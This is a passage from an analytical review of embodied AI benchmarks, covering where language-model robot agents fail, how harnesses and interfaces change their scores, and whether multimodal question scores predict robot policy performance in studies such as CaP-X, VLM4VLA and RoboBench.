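To find out where attempts went wrong, Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the core tasks into stages. A stage is a change in the world that a person would mention when describing the task. Putting a tomato into a closed fridge has three stages:

1. The fridge is open.
2. The tomato is inside.
3. The fridge is closed again.

A stage graph records which stages must come before others. In a longer version of this task, a robot has to carry a tomato and a carton of milk from a car to the fridge. It has to open the garage door and the fridge before it can put either item in the fridge, and it can close the fridge only when both are inside. It can close the car at any time.

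The fridge starts closed, so the closed-fridge stage already counts as met. It stops being met when the robot opens the fridge and has to be met again at the end. The count of completed stages can therefore go down even when the robot does the right thing.

A failed attempt has at most one failure stage. If something irreversible happened, such as a fall, the failure stage is usually the one the robot was working on. Otherwise, it is the stage with the earliest mistake that the agent did not correct. In the Standard version of the groceries task, Claude Opus 5.5 opened the garage door and the fridge and put the tomato inside. The robot then fell while carrying the milk, so the attempt failed at the milk stage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped the tomato while the fridge was still closed, so it failed at the tomato stage.

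These labels show where in the task a failure occurred, but not which part of the decision process went wrong. Dropping the tomato could result from a wrong estimate of its position, a poor plan for the grasp or an inaccurate movement. Wang and colleagues also labelled likely causes, but they based these labels on videos and logs without exact object positions. A hand that closes next to a cup can look the same whether the model misjudged the cup's position or the arm missed the intended spot.

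Perception appears as a cause in only 4% of the Standard failures, and the cause given for 47% of all analysed failures is just "control". Wang and colleagues therefore draw few conclusions from the causes. The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the 17-point gain from exact object states. The controlled runs are better evidence because they measure what happens when the information changes.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the stage graphs and most of the labels for individual attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and reviewed all of them. People defined the categories and corrected earlier versions. Sol is from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which could bias comparisons between Astra and other agents. This matters less when comparing Astra's own runs, because the labels only group its failures and a program checks whether each new attempt succeeds.

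### Precise movements

Wang and colleagues used the failure stages to see where exact object states and resets helped. They classed a stage as precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object, such as inserting a key or catching a ball. A coarse stage only requires the robot to grasp something, get it into a certain area or container, or open or close something.

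In the baseline run, GPT-6 Astra failed 91 tasks at precise stages and 97 at coarse stages. The table shows the percentage of those tasks it solved in each later run.

| | Failed at a precise stage | Failed at a coarse stage |
|---|---|---|
| No additions and no success signal | 19 | 14 |
| Exact object states | 21 | 34 |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 36 | 44 |
| Both | 47 | 67 |
| Privileged setting | 73 | 60 |

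The first row shows roughly how often the agent would succeed just by trying again. Given exact states, the agent solved about 19 more of the tasks with coarse failures than in that row, but only two more of those with precise failures. With resets, it solved 16 more of the tasks with precise failures. It had used a reset or a saved state in 31 of its 33 successes on those tasks.

Exact states helped at stages that require precision once the agent could also reset and try again, raising the share of tasks solved from 36% to 47%. The agent can't predict from a key's exact position how the key will shift in the gripper when it touches the lock. With resets, it can try a movement, use the exact positions to measure how far it missed, and adjust. This explanation is plausible, but the runs don't test it directly.

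Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra failed in different ways to fit the front guard on an electric fan, a stage that requires precision. Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, although it fits only within 5 degrees, and then pushed the whole fan out of place. This failure was labeled as a wrong estimate of the guard's position in the hand. GPT-6 Astra got the guard into place twice, but each time it came off as the hand withdrew its fingers. Knowing the guard's exact position might have helped Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra also needed a way to release the guard without dislodging it.

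The comparison between precise and coarse stages is limited because the tasks differ in more than precision. Most of the failures at precise stages come from athletic tasks, tool use with a robotic hand and puzzles such as threading a rope, while many of those at coarse stages come from household tasks. But leaving out any one group of tasks did not reverse the results. These runs also used only GPT-6 Astra, so an agent with poorer estimates of object positions might gain more from exact states.

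### Agents often fail at the same stage

When several agents failed a task, they often failed at the same stage. Wang and colleagues measured this with the share of pairs of failed attempts that have the same failure stage. If n agents failed and nₖ of them failed at stage k, the share is

D = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In one task, a robot has to catch a ball in a cup, pour it into a slot, catch it again when it rebounds and deliver it to a moving cart. All eight agents failed the Standard version. Seven failed at the second catch and one at the first, so D is (7 × 6) / (8 × 7), or 75%.

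Average agreement over the Standard tests was 61%. It would have been 37% if the agents had failed at random stages, with earlier stages more likely, as in the real results. Weaker agents often fail before they complete anything, which could explain much of the agreement. But the three strongest agents also agreed in 56% of pairs, compared with 31% expected by chance.

However, the agents often failed in different ways. In the ball task, four hit the slot or the ramp with the cup, one held the cup too high, and two never got the ball out of the cup. When two agents failed at the same stage, they shared a visible problem, such as a collision or a lost grip, only 40% of the time. So a developer who knows only that the second catch is hard would not know what to fix.

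Three agents completed the whole ball task in the Privileged setting, so a stage where several agents fail can still be possible. The same kind of stage may also be easier in other tasks. When Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of stage types by difficulty in all but one group of tasks, the ranking held in the remaining group only 55% of the time, close to chance. A high failure rate for pouring or assembling in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how hard it will be in another.

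### The same model in another harness

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the choice of model affected scores among the three strongest agents. Wang and colleagues repeated the 456 Standard tests with some of the models in other companies' harnesses. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 22 | – |
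| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 25 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 25 | 24 |

GPT-6 Astra was 8 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex, which is made by GPT-6 Astra's developer, OpenAI, but 3 points behind in Claude Code. A table with one score per model would not show this reversal.

Some of the effect may come from the adapter Wang and colleagues used to connect the models to other companies' harnesses. The adapter translates messages and changes some of the instructions, so GPT-6 Astra might do better in a version of Claude Code built for it. Gemini 4 Argon may score lower in its own harness, Antigravity CLI, because Antigravity CLI ends the session when Google's content filter blocks a reply, while Codex sends the request again.

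Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar dependence in its own robotics tests. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an existing controller or had simple tools for orientation.

The controlled runs also used only one combination of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Exact object states might help more in a harness that makes images harder to work with, or less in one that often cuts sessions short. Testing this would require repeating the four runs in each harness, which would be expensive because a single Standard attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost about $27 on average at list prices.

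All of these results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues also tested two agents on a physical robot arm, in a game where the player guides a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Each agent had eight trials on the same wire. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 63%. Both may have learned from repeated attempts, this time without saved states, but each agent had one series of trials, so the improvement could also be partly chance.

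## AA-Robotics-Sim: from choosing an action to carrying it out

In PCA-Bench, a decision ends when the model picks a named action from a list. Chen and colleagues avoided movement commands because language models weren't trained on them and would struggle to predict their effects. But a model can connect a name such as "keep driving" with what it knows about the world. They also expected that other software could easily turn a named action into movements.

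That expectation is reasonable for Minecraft, or for a simulated home where a single command picks up a cup, but less so for a robot with hands. Deciding to put a dish in the rack is easy, but when nine language models tried to carry out that action with a simulated humanoid in November 2026, they nearly always failed.

### Foreseeing what a movement will do

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested foresight by giving a model a map of an L-shaped hallway and having it write every steering command for a four-legged robot before the robot set off, with no camera to guide it during the run. Without practice, the models generally struggled. A few practice runs on the same course helped all of them, and Claude Mythos Preview did well after only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs.

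Foresight matters less if the model can see the result of each command and correct errors. PCA-Bench's single questions don't allow this, so Chen and colleagues' reason applies most strongly to tests like theirs. But feedback alone was not enough for the models that Berman and colleagues tested on a simulated arm. These models sent seven-number movement commands, as in EmbodiedBench, and received new images after every movement. The best, Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none.

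Newer models do much better at simple movements. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Neither task leaves much to decide, so the difference probably comes from the precision and contact that the puzzle requires. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the company's own ranking of robot-control systems, puts general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of tasks in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier.

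Lack of training on movement commands is therefore a much weaker reason for avoiding them than it was in 2024, but the models' slowness is now a separate reason. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each command, so the team paused the simulation to give them time. Huxiu reports that when GPT-6 Astra had to control a walking robot directly at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds.

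Most systems therefore leave part of the movement to other software. When GPT-6 Astra controls an arm, for example, it typically chooses a position for the gripper, and a program works out the joint angles. The model's interface to the robot consists of the commands it can give and the information it gets back.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control physical robot arms. AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 followed in November and uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model therefore also has to make the robot walk, look around and use both hands at once.

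| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's mate in one, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away from it |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away from it |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
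| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on the cart, and the hand is open |
| Pour-over | At least 150 ml has gone through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot has at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Walking | The robot reaches its goal without moving a package |

For each task, the model first practises in five episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes, code and reusable skills. It then attempts ten scored episodes, starting each with a fresh copy of those files. The room, lighting and layout differ in each scored episode, as do details such as the melody or the chess puzzle.

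A model could write a general routine for picking up a box and use it in all ten of these new scenes, where a recording of the exact movements from practice would be of little use. The routine would be a high-level action that the model wrote itself, so the score would partly measure how good the routine is.

A solved episode earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. The table shows the three highest scores. I calculated the last column from the other two.

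| Model | Score | Episodes solved, of 100 | Average points in a failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

Claude Fable 5.2 earned about as much partial credit per failed episode as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's lead comes almost entirely from completing more episodes. The two-episode difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be due to chance.

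The averages combine very uneven results across tasks. Every model succeeded in every walking episode, and most played the full melody in most piano episodes. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor. But only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 dishwasher episodes, and no model finished the laundry task with any items in the machine.

The movements each task requires probably explain these differences better than the difficulty of the decision. Piano keys and abacus beads move along fixed paths, whereas a dish can slip and clothes change shape when the robot grips them. The need for precision can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.2 Astra fitted the conveyor part all ten times. The differences also don't follow the difficulty of the decision, since the abacus task requires reading a number and adding to it, while the dishwasher instruction already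 names the object and where it should go.

In the walking task, other software probably kept the robot balanced while the model steered. When Berman and colleagues had models control the same type of humanoid without a ready-made walking controller, no model ever got it to stand up from the floor. Four months later, even the weakest model in AA-Robotics-Sim walked the robot to the goal every time. Better models alone are unlikely to explain so large a change.

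### Finding the mate and moving the piece

In the chess task, the model has to read the position from camera images, find the checkmating move and have the robot play it. PCA-Bench would test only the first two steps.

If a model finds the mate on a share q of the boards and carries out a correct choice with probability r, it solves a share q × r of the scenes. A model that solves six scenes out of ten may have found six mates and played all of them, or found all ten and failed to carry out four. Finding the mate should be easy once the model has read the position correctly, because it can write a short program that tries every legal move. Most failures probably come from misreading the board or from carrying out the move incorrectly.

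The success rule can't distinguish a wrong decision from a failed movement, because it checks only the final board and the hand. Artificial Analysis also publishes videos of episodes, which would show the cause in some cases. If the right piece topples on its way to the right square, the movement failed. But if the robot moves the wrong piece, the model may have chosen that piece, or the hand may have missed its target and gripped a neighbour. If the model wrote down its move before the robot started, a program could score that move separately, which would mostly solve the problem.

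Some failures that look like poor movement also involve a poor decision. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a case from RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests. A model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The high-level choice had been right and the robot was capable of the movement, but the model had chosen the wrong place to grip. A list of actions like "lift the pot" leaves out that decision.

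Language models may be generally weak at this kind of decision. The four language models in RoboColiseum did better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and spatial tasks, but all four did worse than the specialised policy Paimon at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

### Ready-made skills and small steps

One way to avoid such failures is to give the model skills that already work. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) does this with a physical Unitree G1, the same type of robot that Artificial Analysis simulates. GPT Astra chooses a skill, such as "navigate", "pick", "place" or "open drawer", and a target. The skill carries out the movement and returns the result, so the model can change its plan if something fails.

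The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, storing images and a map. Later, someone asked it to fetch their medicine and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of view, but the model found the right drawer in the stored images. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away.

This demonstration and another, in which the robot tidied the kitchen, show that the approach can work, but not how often it does. A success rate for HomeBody would mostly measure whether the model can remember where things are, work out what the person wants and put the steps in order. It would provide little evidence about whether the model could figure out how to grasp a carton.

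*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the movement to the model. The model gives commands such as "move forward by 12.20mm", along with rotations and gripper commands, and a controller converts them into joint movements. Before building the system, the researchers asked six models 240 questions about robot images, divided equally among which type of action should come next, whether the last action had made progress, and whether the current subgoal was complete. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

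| Model | Next action | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 18.8 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 50.0 |

Every model scored lowest on choosing the next action. But Li and colleagues caution that the three kinds of question have different possible answers, so the percentages don't show which ability is hardest. If the progress questions need only a yes or no, a model that guesses would get about half of them right. It would do worse on the action questions if those have more options.

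A simple correction is to measure how far a score lies between guessing and perfection:

(score − g) / (1 − g),

where g is the score from guessing. Suppose there were five equally common types of action. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would then get 0.20 for choosing actions but only 0.10 for judging progress, so action selection would no longer be its weakest ability.

These scores are also a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the right type of action only 36% of the time, but *MotorMind*, using this model, completed 66.7% of the unaltered tasks in LIBERO-PRO, an extension of LIBERO. Some actions marked wrong may have been workable, and a robot that moves 12 mm in the wrong direction can usually move back. When Li and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-6 Sol and kept the interface, success rose to 83.3%.

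High-level commands can also make results worse. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried several ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot at Toloka, which sells data to AI developers. The robot was given two tests, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, it had to put the only object into the only container. In the harder one, it had to pick the named object out of three and put it into the correct one of two containers.

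GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 18 of 20 harder scenes (90%) when it worked from camera images and sent movement commands itself, but in only 5 of 20 easier scenes (25%) when it used text descriptions to choose among predefined movements. Because the two tests differ in both commands and input, they don't show how much of the gap came from the predefined movements. With only 20 scenes per test, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

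Toropov also had GPT-6 Astra write a conventional control program in advance. It succeeded in 12 of the 20 easier scenes and 6 of the 20 harder ones. The program was good at identifying the right object but almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because its author has to anticipate every case.

Programs written in advance can be reliable when the tasks are known. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a physical two-armed robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92% of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop the programs, and the success rate is evidence that the model can foresee or test the effects of movements while it writes code. But the model took no part in the trials, so they don't show whether it can make a good decision when something unexpected happens.

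### CaP-X: the same tasks with different commands

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the commands more systematically. Twelve models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model had 100 trials per task in each setting. In four of the settings, the model wrote only one program per trial and could not correct it.

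- **S1** offers commands that people designed for the tasks, and exact information about the objects.
- **S2** has the same commands, but software has to locate the objects from camera images.
- **S3** replaces the commands with their building blocks, such as finding an object's outline or calculating joint angles, and includes examples of their use.
- **S4** has the same building blocks without the examples.

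Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The drop from S1 to S2 comes from imperfect perception, since the commands are the same. The drop from S2 to S3 probably understates the value of the human-made commands, because the examples given to the models in S3 should have helped them.

Even in S3 and S4, the building blocks spare the models from controlling each joint themselves. Seven of the paper's authors, all experienced in programming robots, wrote programs with the same building blocks and averaged 88.5% success. However, they could test and correct their programs first, while the models had a single attempt.

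Feedback made up for much of the performance the models lost. In further settings, a model could see what its last program had done and then write another. With the building blocks and written descriptions of how the scene had changed, Gemini-3-Pro did better than it had with the human-made commands and only one attempt. Raw camera images lowered success compared with text feedback from the program alone. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training that combines code with images of physical tasks.

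RoboColiseum gave a similar result. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

In two tasks with a wheeled humanoid, Fu and colleagues also recorded separately whether the robot completed part of the task. In one of them, the robot had to find a radio and pick it up. Programs written in a single attempt with the building blocks brought it within a metre of the radio in 18 of 25 trials, but it picked up the radio in only 6, so most failures happened after the robot had arrived. Researchers can then use the videos and logs to find out why. The robot often came so close that it lost sight of the radio or saw it poorly. An improved agent that could reposition the robot succeeded in 14 trials, compared with 9 for a program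 written by a person.

### What belongs to the model and what to the interface

Fu and colleagues recommend testing general-purpose agents mainly with low-level commands, because human-made commands can hide failures. Berman and colleagues worry more that a test without competent controllers may understate what a model could do, including what harm it could cause, since a robot in use will normally have them. Low-level commands are therefore better for finding out how much a model understands about movement, but a safety test should use the controls that the robot will really have.

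A model that leads with one interface may not lead with another. When Berman and colleagues had models control an arm directly, Mythos Preview completed the most tasks. When the models instead supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement, Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it rejected too many good proposals. The reversal resembles the one between harnesses in Embodied First Exam.

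MolmoAct alone did better on these familiar tasks than any of the combinations. A developer who saw only the combined scores might have credited the language models with the successes, even though adding them lowered the success rate. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, combinations with the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. Testing the interface without the language model is therefore an important control whenever the interface can act by itself.

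Small aids can matter as much as large ones. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the camera image to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. Its success rate on ten manipulation tasks rose from 6% to 32%, with no change to the model or the arm.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had the same robot, tasks and amount of practice, so Astra's lead in AA-Robotics-Sim is good evidence that it is better at these tasks under these conditions. It is harder to tell how much the score on an individual task depends on the model and how much on the robot. Five dishes reached the rack, so the dishwasher task was possible, and better decisions or code would presumably have placed more. No laundry reached the drum, so the scores don't show whether the simulated hands could have loaded it. A person could test this by controlling the robot through the same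 interface.

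## VLM4VLA and RoboBench: whether question scores predict robot performance

Testing a vision-language-action model requires training it on robot data and then running it through hundreds of attempts. Testing a multimodal model with questions about pictures takes far less work, so a developer choosing one as the basis for a robot would like to go by its question scores. Whether this works depends on the scores' predictive validity, a term from educational testing for how well a result predicts later performance. An entrance exam has high predictive validity if students with better marks go on to do better in the course.

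### Nine models with the same small addition

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted nine open multimodal models into robot policies in the same way. They added one input token, the action query, to the image and the instruction. The model processes all three together, and a small network turns the result into the robot's next few movements. These additions make up less than 1% of each model, so differences between the finished policies should come mainly from the original models.

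Zhang and colleagues then trained every part of each model on recorded robot demonstrations. They gave each policy only the instruction and one current camera image, leaving out the joint readings so that it could not learn movements from the arm's position alone. They also chose a simpler way of producing movements than π0 uses, because π0's success rate could vary by as much as 20 points across repeated runs from the same starting scene.

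They tested the policies on three simulated benchmarks.

- **Calvin:** The policy trains in three scenes and is then on its own in a fourth with different colours. The score is the average number of tasks completed in a series of five.
- **SimplerEnv:** The policy trains on recordings of a real robot and attempts four tasks in simulation, 24 times each.
- **LIBERO-Long:** The policy attempts ten long tasks, 50 times each.

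| Model | Calvin, tasks of 5 | SimplerEnv, % | LIBERO-Long, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

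Zhang and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on general question sets such as MMBench. The correlation (r) was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long, where models with higher question scores tended to make worse policies.

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Its SimplerEnv lead was narrow, with 58 successes in 96 attempts against 56 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and it depended on one task, stacking one cube on another. Kosmos-2 succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts at that task, while the other eight models together succeeded once. Without that task, Kosmos-2 would rank fifth. The paper's text also ranks Kosmos-2 first on LIBERO-Long, but its table shows Qwen3-VL-2B ahead by four successes in 500 attempts, which is effectively a tie.

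The correlations also need careful interpretation. The question score is an average over 18 question sets for the Qwen models, but it covers only four sets for PaliGemma and one for Kosmos-2. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 scores to allow for these models' narrower training. The positions of three of the nine models on the question scale therefore depend partly on judgement, and the same three have the lowest Calvin results.

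On LIBERO-Long, seven of the nine policies scored between 43% and 47%, which leaves little difference for any question score to predict. Scores vary more on SimplerEnv, but with only nine models, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to 0.40. The true correlation could be zero or even moderately positive, but it is unlikely to be strongly positive.

The original training still helps on robot tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the robot data from random weights instead of its pretrained ones, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv success rate from 48% to 16%.

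### Practice on embodied questions

General question sets contain much that a robot doesn't need, such as college-level science. Questions about robot scenes might be more useful, so Zhang and colleagues took versions of two Qwen models that they or others had trained on such questions, and converted them into policies. One of the question sets, Robo2VLM, includes questions in which the model picks the coloured arrow that shows the robot's next movement, much like questions in BEAR.

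The practice raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's question scores by about 20% on pointing, 15% on a test of spatial understanding and 60% on Robo2VLM's own test. The table shows the results on Calvin.

| Practice before robot training | Calvin, tasks of 5 |
|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-3B**, none | 3.86 |
| Pointing | 3.78 |
| Spatial understanding | 3.85 |
| Distances and sizes in robot scenes | 3.77 |
| Robo2VLM | 3.76 |
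| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B**, none | 4.06 |
| RoboBrain 2.0, a ready-made embodied version | 3.89 |
| Generating images and depth maps | 3.88 |
| Embodied and general questions mixed | 3.98 |

None of the seven versions did better than the original model. The drops in performance were small, and changing only the learning rate moved the results by up to 0.07, so these comparisons are better evidence that the practice didn't help than that it did harm.

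Calvin is also the benchmark on which models with higher question scores made better policies. If the abilities behind those scores had caused the better results, strengthening them should have helped. More likely, the Qwen models differ from PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 in something that improves both question scores and policies, such as the breadth of their original training. General ability could still matter, though, because the extra training strengthened only particular skills. Of the three 7B versions, the one whose training mixture included general questions lost the least performance.

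### Freezing the vision encoder

The vision encoder, which turns an image into features for the language model, may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the robot training with the encoder frozen, so that training did not change its weights.

| | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
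| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

A question score therefore measures a vision encoder that robot training must then change substantially, so the score is less closely related to the finished policy than one might expect.

Freezing the word embeddings, which turn words into numbers, made little difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, not language, is the bottleneck. But word embeddings are only the first step in processing language, and the paper reports no test with the rest of the language model frozen. The experiment shows that the vision encoder has to change, but not whether the language model does too.

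The encoder might have needed to change only because simulated images look different from photographs. To check this, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the movements in recordings of a real robot, and then trained the policy with the encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv was 45.7% when the encoder could change in the first stage and 28.0% when it couldn't, which is about the same as without the first stage. The recordings contain no simulated images, so the encoder must have learned something useful for movement. However, both stages used the same recordings, so the first stage partly made up for training that the encoder missed in the second.

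### RoboBench: other questions, the same robot results

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *RoboBench* that question scores predict robot performance. Their 6,092 questions cover five abilities: understanding instructions, perceiving a scene, planning, predicting where and how to act on an object, and diagnosing failures. Much of the material comes from recordings of real robots.

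Some of these questions don't depend on the image. GPT-5.4 scored 56.2 on perception with images and 27.1 without them, but on long plans it scored slightly higher without images (73.7) than with them (70.9). As with EmbodiedBench's household tasks, the text apparently contains most of what a model needs to write an acceptable plan.

In a revised version of *RoboBench*, Luo and colleagues compared eight models' scores with robot results on Calvin and LIBERO-Long. They followed the procedure Zhang and colleagues used in *VLM4VLA*, and their robot results match that paper's after rounding, except that Kosmos-2 is left out. The two papers therefore compare different questions with the same robot results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

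| Questions about | r with Calvin | r with LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| The robot and its viewpoint | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| Objects | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| The scene | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Where to touch and how to move an object | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Where the robot should stand | 0.08 | −0.68 |
| Errors in carrying out a movement | −0.06 | −0.26 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that Calvin rewards perception because the policy has to cope with an unfamiliar scene, while LIBERO-Long depends more on knowing how to handle objects. This is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it. With n models, a correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level only if

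|r| > t / √(n − 2 + t²),

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight models, t is 2.45 and the threshold is about 0.71. Even if two scores had nothing to do with each other, one sample of eight in twenty would produce a correlation beyond 0.71 in one direction or the other.

Only the correlations for objects and scenes on Calvin are significant at the 5% level. Since the table has twelve correlations, a stricter threshold makes sense. The simplest correction divides the 5% by twelve, and then only the correlation for objects remains significant.

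The eight models also come from only two families, two from PaliGemma and six from Qwen, so they aren't independent cases. The PaliGemma models scored 17 and 18 on the object questions and did worst on Calvin, while the Qwen models scored between 41 and 52 on those questions. Among the six Qwen models alone, the correlation between question scores and Calvin performance is −0.23 for object questions and −0.03 for scene questions. The question scores therefore separated the two families but didn't identify the better Qwen models.

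The LIBERO-Long correlations are even weaker evidence. On the questions about touching and moving objects, all eight models scored between 17% and 28%, and GPT-5.4 without images scored about 26%, so the correlation of 0.68 is based on differences between models that were mostly close to guessing. The correlation for questions about where the robot should stand is equally large but negative, and it shrinks to −0.17 without Qwen3-VL-2B.

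A study would need about 29 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) looks for a different predictor in the models' internal representations before any robot training. But its test on these models uses SimplerEnv results from eight of the same nine, so the small sample is also a problem there.

Both *VLM4VLA* and *RoboBench* support using question scores to choose a Qwen model over PaliGemma for tasks like Calvin's. Neither supports using them to choose among the Qwen models, or using scores for general or perceptual ability to predict performance on LIBERO-Long.

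### GrinningFace: knowledge that doesn't reach the movement

A question score can also fail to predict success because robot training damages the knowledge that the questions measured. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, tested this with GrinningFace, a task in which a robot arm has to put a cube on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. Emojis are common on the internet but rare in robot data, so a policy that recognises emojis it didn't see in robot training must have kept that knowledge from the original multimodal model.

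Execution succeeds if the cube ends up on any of the cards. Recognition is the share of those attempts in which it is the right card, so

overall success = execution × recognition.

Unlike the chess task in AA-Robotics-Sim, this task separates recognition errors, such as putting the cube on the wrong card, from execution errors, such as dropping it on the table.

The original model, PaliGemma, recognised 89% of the emojis the researchers had kept out of the final training. On a real robot, they gave each policy 30 attempts at a simpler version of the task, in which the gripper only had to touch the right card.

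| Robot training | Touched a card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Original model frozen during general robot training | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Combined with naming emojis on a table | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

With standard training, the robot moved perfectly but chose correctly hardly more often than the 10 times in 30 expected by chance. With practice at naming emojis, it chose about as well as expected from the original model's 89%. How well the same question score predicted the robot's choices therefore depended on how the developers trained it.

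That practice helped only when the emojis appeared as printed cards in the robot's scene. Pairing the original emoji symbols with questions about what they show did not help. Because the practice matched the task closely, broader knowledge may be harder to preserve.

Preserving knowledge also slows learning. In simulation, policies that stayed close to the original model recognised over 90% of the emojis, but they needed about 20,000 training steps to learn a simple movement that the standard policy learned in 2,000 to 5,000. Together with the frozen-encoder results in *VLM4VLA*, this suggests that the model has to change to control a robot well, but that the changes can erase the knowledge that made it a good starting point.

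### RoMA: better control at the same question scores

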